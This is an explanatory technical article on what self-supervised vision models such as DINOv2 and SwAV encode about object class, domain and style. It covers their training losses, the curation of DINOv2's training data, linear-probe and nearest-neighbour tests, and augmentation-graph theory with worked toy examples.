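# Class, Domain and Style in Self-Supervised Vision Features: What DINOv2 and Similar Models Encode

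## What the features are, and three ways to ask what they encode

A self-supervised vision model is a neural network that learns from unlabeled images alone to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. It trains on a task whose answers come from the images, such as matching two crops of the same photograph. Engineers then use the features for other purposes, such as identifying a bird's species, estimating the distance to a wall, or finding every picture of a particular building. DINOv2, a family of models that researchers at Meta and Inria published in 2023, is among the most widely used.

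An image's features may encode more than the kind of object it shows. For a picture of a dog, they may also encode whether it is a photograph or an ink drawing, how sharp or grainy it is, and which camera was used. For a microscope image of a tumour, they may encode traces of the hospital it came from, left by that hospital's dyes and scanner. Whether they do, and how strongly, matters in practice because a classifier that relies on these traces may fail on images from another hospital.

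### From an image to a vector

The trained network is called the encoder. It outputs a vector, a list of numbers usually called the features or embedding. DINOv2 comes in four sizes, with vectors of 384, 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so two images can be compared by the distance between their vectors. Features are "frozen" when the encoder's weights no longer change.

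DINOv2's encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It divides the image into a grid of square patches, converts each patch's pixels into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class (CLS) token, at the start of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any part of the image. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each of which can update every vector with information from all the others. The output is one patch token for each patch and one CLS token for the whole image. DINOv2's patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patch tokens.

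The name "class token" is left over from supervised training, in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a classifier to the token and trained on labelled images. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, kept the token and its name but trained it without labels, as *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) points out. In DINO, the token gathers information from the entire image.

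*Beyond Compression* (2026) reports that a linear readout recovers less about an image's spatial frequencies (its mix of coarse and fine detail) from DINOv2's CLS token than from its patch tokens. A finding about texture in one kind of token may therefore not hold for the other.

### How DINOv2 learns

Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. At each step, the program cuts random crops from one image. The default recipe, which *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) examines, uses two large crops, each covering 32% to 100% of the image, and eight small ones, each covering 5% to 32%. The program then randomly alters the crops by shifting colours, blurring, or inverting bright pixels. These random changes, including the cropping, are called augmentations. The student processes all ten crops, and the teacher processes only the two large ones.

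Each network ends in a projection head, a few extra layers that turn the CLS token into scores on a long list of "prototypes" (about 128,000 in DINOv2). Prototypes are slots without names. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, converts them into shares that add up to one. Let pₜ(k) be the teacher's share for prototype k on one large crop, and pₛ(k) the student's share on a different crop of the same image. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, give the loss as

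L(DINO) = −Σₖ pₜ(k) · log pₛ(k)

This is the cross-entropy, and for a given teacher output it is smallest when the student's shares equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher puts 0.9 on one prototype. That prototype adds 0.62 to the loss if the student puts 0.5 on it, but only 0.09 if the student also puts 0.9 on it. With ten crops there are 18 pairs of a large teacher crop and a different student crop, and the program sums the loss over all of them.

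Only the student learns from this loss. The teacher's weights θₜ follow the student's weights θₛ as a slow running average:

θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

In DINOv2, λ rises from 0.994 to 1, so the teacher's weights move 0.6% of the way toward the student's at each step at the start of training and stop changing by the end. The averaging helps because it gives the student a better target to match. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's teacher had better features than its student throughout training.

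The networks could satisfy the loss trivially by giving every image the same output. Two adjustments to the teacher's scores prevent this. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no prototype gets the largest share for every image, and sharpening (a low softmax temperature) keeps the shares from becoming equal. DINOv2 replaces the running mean with the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, which balances the use of prototypes within a batch.

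A further loss, from an earlier method named iBOT, applies the same idea to patches. The program hides some of the student's patches behind a placeholder and leaves the teacher's view intact. At each hidden position i the student has to match the teacher's prototype shares for that patch:

L(iBOT) = −Σᵢ pₜᵢ · log pₛᵢ

The last term, KoLeo, concerns the features themselves. For a batch of n images, let dᵢ be the distance from image i's vector to its nearest neighbour in the batch, after scaling all vectors to length one. Then

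L(KoLeo) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log dᵢ

As two vectors approach each other, log dᵢ falls without limit and the loss grows, so training pushes close neighbours apart. *Learning latent progression states from spatial heterogeneity in uterine histopathology* (2026), which continues this training on tissue images, writes the total loss as the weighted sum L(DINO) + a·L(iBOT) + b·L(KoLeo). Oquab and colleagues set the KoLeo weight to 0.1 and apply the term to CLS tokens. The term does not depend on class or domain, so it pushes two photographs of the same breed of dog apart as strongly as a photograph and a drawing at the same distance.

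Sunagad and colleagues retrained a large vision transformer with parts of the training recipe missing, to find which parts produce features that separate classes. They scored each version by whether an image's nearest neighbours in feature space share its category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

| What the student had to match | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two large and eight small crops of one image, plus hidden patches | 80.4% |
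| Two large and eight small crops of one image | 79.1% |
| Two large crops of one image | 72.4% |
| One large and eight small crops of one image | 47.0% |
| Large crops from two different images of one category | 31.0% |
| One large crop under four different colour distortions | 22.4% |
| Hidden patches only | 1.8% |

Most of what the features encode about object classes comes from training on pairs of large, displaced crops of the same image. Training a network to ignore colour changes helps only a little. More surprisingly, pairing images by category scored only 31.0%, far worse than pairing crops with no category information. These runs used 1.3 million images, compared with DINOv2's 142 million, and Sunagad and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions may change at larger scale.

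*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes augmentation as a way to make features insensitive to "style" transformations, and adds that the choice of augmentations rests on prior knowledge about images. But DINO's augmentations cover only a narrow range of styles. They include colour shifts and blur, but not turning a photograph into a woodcut. Two crops of a woodcut are both woodcuts, so the matching task doesn't require the network to discard that information.

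Users also discard the projection head, where the loss applies, and take the features from the encoder's output. Scardecchia explains that such networks tend to discard information because this makes the matching easier, and users hope to extract the features before that happens. If the loss makes the head's output insensitive to colour, the encoder's output may be less so.

Meta trained only the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion weights, as described above. It trained the three smaller public versions to match the outputs of that model, which stayed fixed, and did not hide any patches.

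### The 142 million images

None of these losses uses labels, but human categories did influence the choice of training images. Oquab and colleagues started from about 1.2 billion distinct web images and kept those that resembled images in existing curated datasets. They measured resemblance with another self-supervised encoder, trained on ImageNet-22k, a collection of 14 million images that people had sorted into about 21,000 categories.

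The DINOv2 team retrieved the four nearest web images for each image in ImageNet-22k, and 32 for each image in ImageNet-1k, the subset with 1,000 categories. They used a coarser method for smaller datasets of birds, cars, food, street scenes and so on. They sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters, drew from the clusters that contained a dataset's own images, and took at most a million images per dataset.

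The result, LVD-142M, has 142,109,386 images. Of these, 111,982,774 (79%) are either ImageNet-22k itself or images retrieved for one of the two ImageNet collections. Artworks and textures are scarce. The team added up to a million images each for a Metropolitan Museum collection and a texture dataset, or up to 0.7% of the total apiece.

DINOv2 is still self-supervised, since its loss uses no labels and the network never receives the word "spaniel". But people's decision to make spaniels a category affected how many spaniel images it was trained on. Its features may separate ImageNet's classes well partly because the training set was built around those classes. Oquab and colleagues did find that curated images gave better features than a random web sample on most of their benchmarks.

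### Class, domain and style

A class is a category that a user wants to predict, such as dog, cat, tumour or healthy tissue. A domain is the shared source or production method of a group of images. The standard example is the benchmark in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which has four domains: photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings. Slides from one hospital also form a domain. Style is how an image looks apart from what it shows, including its colour, texture, brushwork and rendering.

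Domain and style overlap but are not the same. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines a domain as data drawn from one joint distribution of images and labels. By that definition, two hospitals with identical scanners and dyes are different domains if one treats more advanced cancers, even though the style would be the same in both.

Whether a property of an image counts as class or domain depends on the task. In one of the benchmarks Oquab and colleagues used to test DINOv2, images are classified by surface texture, so texture is the class. Someone attributing paintings needs to recognize the painter's style, while someone counting the horses in those paintings wants to ignore it. Even within one task, domain-specific information can help identify the class. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the example of a fish whose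 outline is common to sketches and photographs, while the ocean behind it appears only in the photographs. The ocean belongs to the domain but helps identify the fish, and an encoder that discarded everything specific to a domain would lose such cues.

For this reason "the encoder keeps style" is neither praise nor blame until someone names the task.

### Reading the features: probes and neighbours

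The standard method is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute the features x of many labelled images, and train a linear classifier on them. With two classes, the classifier computes w · x + b and uses the sign to choose between them; with more, it computes one such score per class and picks the class with the highest. The same method works for any labelled property, so a probe can be trained to predict which hospital a medical image came from as well as which disease it shows.

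A "linear probe" result often comes from a search over many classifiers. Oquab and colleagues trained 52, combining 13 learning rates, features from the last layer or the last four, and the CLS token with or without the average of the patch tokens. They reported the one that did best on the validation images. The result measures what a well-tuned linear classifier can extract from the encoder, which is more than the CLS token alone contains.

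The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test requires no additional training. It stores the features of labelled images, finds the k stored vectors closest to a new image's vector, and predicts its label by a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues weighted the votes and found that k = 20 consistently worked well. They adopted the test because linear probe results varied a good deal with settings such as the learning rate.

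A linear probe and k-NN can give different results on the same features because they weight directions differently. A probe may give a large weight to a direction in which the features hardly vary and ignore the rest, while k-NN counts every direction in proportion to its spread. *Procedural Core* (2026) similarly explains that its linear probes showed smaller differences between models than k-NN did because a trained classifier can partly compensate for weaker features.

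### Three questions, four groups of points

"Do the features encode class or domain?" is three questions. Decodability is how accurately a linear probe recovers a property. Dominance is how strongly a property affects the distances between features and the directions in which they vary most. Transfer is how well a probe trained in one domain works in another. Decodability matters for a classifier that will be trained on labelled slides from one hospital and used there. Dominance matters for image search, which returns the images with the nearest features. Transfer matters when a classifier trained at one hospital will be used at another.

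A toy example with two numbers per image, a class coordinate followed by a domain coordinate, is enough to show how the three questions differ. The images form four groups of equal size: cat photographs, cat sketches, dog photographs and dog sketches. All the images in a group share one point.

| Group | Original positions | Class coordinate flipped in sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photographs | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
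| Dog photographs | (−1, 5) | (−1, 5) |
| Cat sketches | (1, −5) | (−1, −5) |
| Dog sketches | (−1, −5) | (1, −5) |

In the original positions, a probe that uses the sign of the class coordinate classifies every animal correctly, and one that uses the sign of the domain coordinate always distinguishes photographs from sketches, so both properties are perfectly decodable.

Domain nevertheless accounts for most of the variance. The class coordinate has variance 1 and the domain coordinate has variance 25, so class accounts for 1/26 of the total, or about 4%. The cat photographs are at distance 2 from the dog photographs, the nearest other group, and at distance 10 from the cat sketches. A k-NN test would still label a new cat photograph correctly if the stored collection contained enough cat photographs. Without them, its nearest neighbours would all be dog photographs.

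Transfer is perfect all the same. Train the class probe on photographs, apply it to sketches, and the sign of the class coordinate gives the right answer every time. (There is a catch. In photographs the domain coordinate is always 5, so the training data cannot rule out a probe that also uses it. The rule "cat if the two numbers add up to more than 5" is flawless on photographs and calls every sketch a dog. Ordinary training from zero weights on balanced classes gives the domain coordinate no weight, but that is a fact about the training of the probe, and the features do not guarantee it.)

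Flipping the class coordinate in the sketches, as in the right-hand column, leaves the four occupied points and the variances of the two coordinates unchanged. A probe trained on either domain alone classifies that domain perfectly, but the photograph probe gets every sketch wrong. A single linear probe trained on both domains gets at most three of the four groups right, because no straight line separates the cats from the dogs. A claim that class is decodable therefore needs to specify in which domain, or across which mixture of domains.

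Stretching the class coordinate from ±1 to ±25 raises its share of the variance from 1/26 to 25/26, but the transferred probe still fails on every sketch. It fails even though the images are unambiguous. Work on domain shift commonly assumes that the same image would get the same label in every domain, and that assumption holds here because the two coordinates together still determine the animal. The probe fails because the meaning of the class coordinate, taken alone, is reversed in sketches.

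Real networks show the same separations in milder form. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. The network classified new inputs perfectly by either feature, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for around 5%. It was tiny and trained with labels, so these figures aren't evidence about DINOv2, but they show that ordinary training can produce a gap between decodability and dominance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) measures decodability, share of variance and transfer separately in pretrained vision models.

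Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings, and they also distinguish decoding from transfer. They train and test an ordinary decoder on trials from all conditions, but they test a cross-condition decoder on conditions left out of its training, as *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a result similar to the flipped sketches. A classifier learned from brain activity during a chase game whether the player's own position was on the left or the right of the screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to activity related to the prey the player was chasing, but 0.32 for the prey the player had left alone, where chance is 0.5. A score that far below chance means that the information is present but the axis points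 the other way, whereas a score near chance would have left open whether the information was present at all.

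## Theory: why training without labels can separate both classes and domains

A self-supervised loss uses no class or domain labels, but whether a probe transfers depends on how the trained features arrange both classes and domains. Three theoretical papers derive the arrangement that training should produce in idealised versions of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to two augmentations of one image and dissimilar features to different images.

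### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, start from a graph. Each node is an augmented image, such as one particular crop with one particular colour shift. The weight of the edge between nodes x and x′ is the probability of getting both of them by augmenting the same original:

w(x, x′) = E[A(x | o) · A(x′ | o)]

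Here o is a random original image, and A(x | o) is the probability that augmenting o yields x. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have an edge weight near zero, because almost no original image could yield both. Images of two very different French bulldogs may also have no edge between them, but a chain of images of intermediate French bulldogs links them. The graph covers every image that could occur. A graph of the training images alone would have almost no edges between images, since two training images almost never yield the same crop.

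Clusters in a graph show up in its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node. Replacing every node's number with the weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers multiplies all the numbers by the same constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is large, strongly linked nodes have similar numbers, so the leading eigenvectors are nearly constant within a cluster and differ between clusters.

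HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that recovers these eigenvectors without ever building the graph:

L(f) = −2 · E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²]

Here x and x⁺ are two augmentations of the same original image, and x⁻ comes from an independently drawn original. The first term rewards large dot products between matching images, and the second penalises nonzero dot products between unrelated ones.

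Let Ā be the matrix of edge weights, each divided by the square root of the product of its two nodes' total weights. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the features f(x), each multiplied by the square root of its node's total weight. Expanding the squared difference ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² gives exactly L(f) plus a constant. Minimising the loss with k-dimensional features therefore means finding the best rank-k approximation of Ā. By a classical theorem, the solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of Ā, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation. The rotation makes no difference to a linear probe, because the probe's weights can undo it.

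The guarantee for linear probes rests on three assumptions:

- Some classifier can recover the label from a single augmented image with error at most ε.
- The graph has at most m clusters. However one cuts it into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a fraction φ or more of its edge weight leading outside.
- The network is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss.

If the features have more than 2m dimensions and at least two dimensions per class, the best linear probe has an error of order ε/φ², ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, ε/φ² is 0.01 when ε = 0.0001 and φ = 0.1. A class may consist of several clusters, so "dog" can cover many breeds that augmentation never connects.

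The label in this theorem can also be a domain, such as "drawing or photograph". A crop of an ink drawing usually still looks like an ink drawing, so ε should be small for this label too, and the same bound applies. The same features can therefore make both class and domain decodable. But the result concerns probes trained with labels from the whole graph, so it doesn't establish which property dominates or whether a probe trained on photographs works on drawings.

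### Content is whatever augmentation leaves alone

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a set of hidden variables generates each image. It defines "content" as the variables that augmentation never changes and "style" as those that augmentation may change. An object's position counts as style if cropping shifts it. The brushwork of a painting, which would ordinarily be called style, counts as content if no augmentation alters it.

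Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are two views of an image and H is the entropy of the output, which grows as the outputs spread out more evenly. At the minimum, g(x) encodes all of the content and none of the style. If the output depended on a style variable, it would sometimes differ between two views, which would raise the first term. If it omitted some content, it would have less variation with which to raise the entropy.

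The proof assumes that the hidden variables are continuous and that the image determines them. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and the output must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with extra dimensions uses them to encode some style. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

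A probe may recover style even under ideal conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran a simulation with five content and five style variables, then used nonlinear regression to predict both from the learned features. When all the variables were independent, R² (where 1 is perfect prediction) was 1.00 for content and about 0.07 for style. When style depended on content, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. Much of the style in that simulation can be predicted from the content, so features that encode content also carry information about style.

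They then trained encoders on rendered images of seven 3D objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, under varying position, rotation and lighting. The scores below show how well the features predicted three of the properties.

| Augmentations in training | Object class | Background colour | Object position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Large crops only | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
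| Small crops only | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Small crops alone produced features that encode the background colour and little else, while large crops also preserved the object's own colour (0.87). Class accuracy was 0.14, about one in seven, which is no better than guessing. Two crops of an image usually share a background colour, so the network could match them by colour alone. Adding colour distortion prevented this, and the features then separated the classes perfectly.

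The theory partly fails here. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, so class is content in every row and should always score 1.00. It did score 1.00 when von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hidden variables directly and rendered a new image, instead of distorting the pixels. With ordinary augmentations, an easy cue displaced a harder one that should also have survived under the theorem.

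Applied to domains, the theorem predicts that features will keep the difference between a photograph and a woodcut, because DINO's augmentations leave it intact. This difference is content in the theorem's sense, even though it looks like style to a person. The same is true of any trace a hospital's scanner leaves in its images, if the augmentations preserve it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging because the choice of augmentations implicitly decides what counts as content.

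### A worked example with four images

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) showed that a classifier can transfer from one domain to another even when the domains remain distinguishable in the features. Many transfer methods try to make them indistinguishable. The paper extended the augmentation graph to images from two domains, with labels in only one.

The simplest case has four nodes: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Augmentation can approximately turn one into another. A crop that keeps 8% of the image may show only a patch of texture that could belong to either class, and removing the colour makes a photo look more like a sketch.

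Let the edge weights be s = 10 for the same class and domain, d = 5 for the same domain only, c = 2 for the same class only, and n = 1 for neither. Only the ratios matter. An augmentation would produce these ratios if it kept both class and domain 72% of the time, changed only the class 19%, only the domain 7%, and both 2%.

By symmetry, each of the graph's four eigenvectors is a pattern of plus and minus ones. The clock sketch's edges to the four nodes, in the order above, have weights 10, 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying these weights by the domain pattern (+, +, −, −) and adding the results gives 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12, the eigenvalue of that pattern. The same calculation with the other three patterns gives their eigenvalues.

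| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | s + d + c + n | 18 | 16.5 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | s + d − c − n | 12 | 13.5 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | s − d + c − n | 6 | 4.5 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | s − d − c + n | 4 | 5.5 |

If the features have three dimensions and c = 2, training keeps the constant, domain and class patterns and drops the mixed one. The constant is the same for every image, so the two useful coordinates are ±√12 for domain and ±√6 for class, up to a common scale.

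Domain accounts for 12/18, or two thirds, of the variance in these features. The clock sketch is closer to the butterfly sketch (distance 4.9) than to the clock photo (6.9), so its nearest neighbour has the same domain but a different class. Yet, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example, a class probe trained on the sketches transfers perfectly to the photos. Shen and colleagues assume a penalty on large weights, which keeps the probe from using the domain coordinate.

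If c drops from 2 to 0.5, augmentation connects a clock photo to a clock sketch less often than to a butterfly sketch. The class eigenvalue falls to 4.5, below the mixed one at 5.5, so training keeps the mixed pattern instead. This is the flipped arrangement from the cat-and-dog example, so a probe trained on sketches gets every photo wrong. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) gives another toy example of such a reversal, where weak augmentation leads to 0% accuracy on a new domain and aggressive augmentation leads to 100%.

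By the formulas in the table, the domain eigenvalue exceeds the class eigenvalue by 2(d − c), so domain dominates if augmentation changes the class more readily than the domain. The class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by 2(c − n), so transfer works if two images of the same class in different domains have a stronger link than two images that differ in both class and domain. These conditions are separate, so strong domain information does not by itself predict poor transfer.

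The number of classes also matters. Shen and colleagues derive the eigenvalues for any number of classes and domains. With ten classes, two domains and the original weights, the domain direction has an eigenvalue of 44, and each of the nine class directions has an eigenvalue of 6. Domain is by far the strongest single direction, but the class directions together account for more variance, 54 against 44. A plot of the two leading directions could show two separate clusters, sketches and photos, even though most of the variance concerns class.

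The full theorem replaces each node with many images and draws the edges at random, with a probability that depends only on whether two images share a class and whether they share a domain. It requires s to be larger than c and d, and c and d to be larger than n. If the features have one more dimension than there are classes, a probe trained on the source domain has an error on the target domain that shrinks toward zero as the number of images per group grows. In the same setting, a linear classifier can also tell the domains apart with an error that shrinks toward zero.

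Real augmentation graphs lack this symmetry. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops it and requires essentially one thing of how the domains relate, which is that links between domains are sufficiently stronger for images of the same class than for images of different classes. It still assumes that the graph forms clusters with weak links between them. The argument is easiest to follow when the features have enough dimensions for their dot products to reproduce the edge weights. A classifier that compares a clock photo with each sketch then computes 2 for the clock and 1 for the butterfly, and chooses correctly. If c = 0.5, it computes 0.5 for the clock and 1 for the butterfly, and chooses wrongly.

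The condition also explains why features can transfer across both domains and classes. Shen and colleagues found that a cat-or-dog classifier can transfer from photos to sketches, and that a photo-or-sketch classifier can transfer from dogs to cats. The condition covers both cases because it requires only that a dog photo have a stronger link to a dog sketch than to a cat sketch. A stricter condition, requiring same-class links to be stronger than same-domain links, could explain only one of them.

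### Measurements on SwAV features

Shen and colleagues tested the theory on SwAV, a 2020 method that trains a network to predict one crop's prototype from another crop of the same image. They used two image collections, DomainNet and Living-17. The version of DomainNet they chose has 40 classes of objects in photographs, sketches, paintings and clipart. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, and its two domains contain different kinds of animal from each class, such as different species of ape.

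For comparison, they trained a domain-adversarial network (DANN), which learns classes from labelled source images while its encoder learns to make each image's domain hard for a second network to identify. The table gives the percentage of heavily augmented test images that a linear classifier on frozen features put in the wrong group when choosing between two.

| Features | Same domain, different class | Same class, different domain | Both different |
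|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV, DomainNet | 7.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| DANN, DomainNet | 5.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| SwAV, Living-17 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| DANN, Living-17 | 3.4 | 18.0 | 3.4 |

On DomainNet, SwAV's features made it about as easy to tell a clock photo from a clock sketch as from a butterfly photo. Adversarial training nearly doubled the error for domains but left them clearly distinguishable. These figures measure how easily class and domain can be decoded, not how much of the variance each accounts for, so the closeness of 7.0 and 7.5 isn't evidence that the two are equally dominant.

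Having separable domains did not clearly hurt SwAV's transfer between them. After further training on labelled images from one DomainNet domain, SwAV correctly classified 44.9% of images in another, averaged over 12 pairs of domains, compared with 45.8% for DANN with the same strong augmentations. SwAV's accuracy ranged from 25% (clipart to paintings) to 67% (paintings to photographs). On Living-17, SwAV reached 75.1% and DANN 71.3%.

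Checking the theory's condition requires estimates of c, d and n for real images. Shen and colleagues also used classification errors to estimate these, reasoning that groups with many augmented images in common are hard to tell apart. Networks trained from scratch on DomainNet images gave 32.9 for d, 27.4 for c and 25.1 for n. Networks that started from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, gave 1.4 for d, 4.6 for c and 0.5 for n. Both sets of estimates satisfy the condition for transfer, since c exceeds n. But d exceeds c only for the networks trained from scratch. Because that comparison decides dominance in the four-image example, the theory can't settle on this evidence whether domain or class should dominate.

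The ratios c/n and d/n also tracked which transfers worked best. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, a formula that raises each ratio to a fitted exponent explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's relative accuracy. The exponent was 14.9 for c/n and 2.7 for d/n, which fits the theory's emphasis on same-class links, though 12 pairs is a small sample. Shen and colleagues also ran a stronger test that changed the links directly. On four classes of Living-17, they pretrained only on the images whose domain a classifier could identify most confidently, which left out the images that bridge the domains. Accuracy on the target domain was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

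They also compared the directions that linear classifiers use. On DomainNet, the weights of the class and domain classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.018, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This supports the idea that class and domain information lie along different directions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because two random directions would be about as close to perpendicular. SwAV's network was a ResNet-50, which normally outputs 2,048 numbers, and random directions in a space that large have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018.

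Comparing classifiers for the same class trained in two different domains is more informative. Their cosine similarity was 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17. Both values are well above chance, so the class directions partly agree across domains, as transfer requires. Both are also far below 1, the value in the four-image example, where the two classifiers would be identical.

How the probe is trained also makes a large difference. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen and colleagues pretrained an encoder with the spectral loss on both domains of Living-17. An ordinary linear probe, trained with logistic regression on the source domain, scored 54.7% on the target. A classifier that used the average features of each source class as its weights scored 67.4%, though it did worse on the source domain. Multiplying those averages by the features' covariance matrix, which emphasises the directions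 of greatest variance, raised the target score to 72.0%. A standard probe's poor transfer score can therefore understate how well a classifier using the same features could transfer.

### How far the theory reaches DINOv2

None of these theorems covers DINOv2's loss, which trains a student to match a teacher's prototype shares. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to BYOL, an earlier method that also uses a moving-average teacher. SwAV doesn't use the spectral loss either, but its features behaved roughly as Shen and colleagues predicted. Because SwAV and DINOv2 both use prototypes and multiple crops, this gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from DINOv2, but doesn't prove it.

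A newer result avoids the problem by starting from the geometry of the features, whatever loss produced them. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) measures the variance within a class only along the line that joins two class averages, and divides it by the squared distance between those averages. In the four-image example with c = 2, this ratio is 0, because all the variation among clocks lies along the domain direction. The older measure, which sums the variance of both classes over all directions, gives (12 + 12)/24 = 1 and wrongly suggests that the classes overlap badly.

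Luthra and colleagues report that the directional ratio falls sharply during self-supervised training, while the total variance within classes stays large. They found this with several training methods, including contrastive learning, masked prediction and distillation, the student-teacher approach that DINO uses. They also prove that if the ratio is small for two independent, balanced labelings, the directions that separate them must be nearly perpendicular. Class and domain are independent when every domain contains the same mix of classes. If most of the tumour slides come from one hospital, class and domain are not independent, and the proof does not apply.

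The largest gap is in the pretraining data. Shen and colleagues pretrained SwAV on unlabelled images from both the source and the target domain, so every sketch they tested on came from a domain the network had trained on. On Living-17, pretraining on both domains gave 75.1% accuracy on the target domain, compared with 62.7% for pretraining on the source alone. DINOv2's users often apply it to images unlike most of the 142 million it was trained on, such as slides from a new hospital. The augmentation graph has no nodes for such images, and we can't use the theorems to predict where the encoder will place them.

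*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends the theory to data that differ from the pretraining set. The key quantity is how far each class's average features move between the pretraining data and the new data. In experiments on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, this shift closely predicted accuracy across corruption types and severities. The relationship also held for an encoder whose pretraining data were unavailable, where clusters replaced the original classes.

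## How well classes can be read from the frozen features

Researchers usually test for class information on ImageNet-1k. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, mostly photographs. They fall into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%. In 2023 Oquab and colleagues ran a linear probe and a k-NN test on frozen features from DINOv2 and other encoders.

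| Encoder | Training data | Linear probe | k-NN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (largest) | LVD-142M | 86.5% | 83.5% | 3.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | LAION-2B, with captions | 86.2% | 83.2% | 3.0 |
| iBOT | ImageNet-22k | 82.3% | 72.9% | 9.4 |
| Mugs | ImageNet-1k | 82.1% | 80.2% | 1.9 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1k | 76.6% | 49.4% | 27.2 |

OpenCLIP learned to match web images with their captions, which often name the object. The other four learned from images alone. iBOT and Mugs are close relatives of DINO, while MAE (masked autoencoder) learned to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images. DINOv2 separates ImageNet's classes about as well as OpenCLIP, without learning from captions. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the same classes, DINOv2 was slightly ahead, at 78.4% against 77.2%.

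Fine-tuning, which lets the encoder's weights change during training on the labels, raised DINOv2's ImageNet score from 86.5% to 88.5%, and from 86.7% to 88.9% at a higher image resolution. The team used an existing fine-tuning recipe without adjusting it, so a larger gain may be possible, but the frozen features already provide most of the network's performance on ImageNet.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), working outside Meta, measured the three smaller DINOv2 models again in *CODI* and got scores within 0.7 points of the original figures on both tests.

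### What the distance between the two tests reveals

A probe on MAE's features reaches 76.6% accuracy, so they contain a good deal of class information. But a vote among an image's nearest neighbours gets its class wrong about half the time, so the distances between features must depend largely on something other than class. This is probably because filling in missing pixels requires detailed information about colour, texture and position, which then accounts for much of the variance in the features. That variance affects k-NN more because k-NN measures distance over all feature directions, including those a probe can learn to ignore.

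iBOT and Mugs make the same point more neatly. A linear probe gets almost the same accuracy from both, yet Mugs is 7.3 points better by k-NN. Anyone choosing between them for image search would learn nothing from the probe scores.

DINOv2 improved on iBOT mostly in k-NN accuracy. Oquab and colleagues started from their own reproduction of iBOT and added changes one at a time, training a large vision transformer on ImageNet-22k. Together, the changes raised k-NN accuracy from 74.5% to 82.0%, but probe accuracy only from 83.2% to 84.5%. KoLeo, the term that pushes close neighbours apart, produced the largest single gain in k-NN accuracy, 2.3 points, and raised probe accuracy by 0.6 points. The pattern is partly deliberate, because the team was optimising for k-NN.

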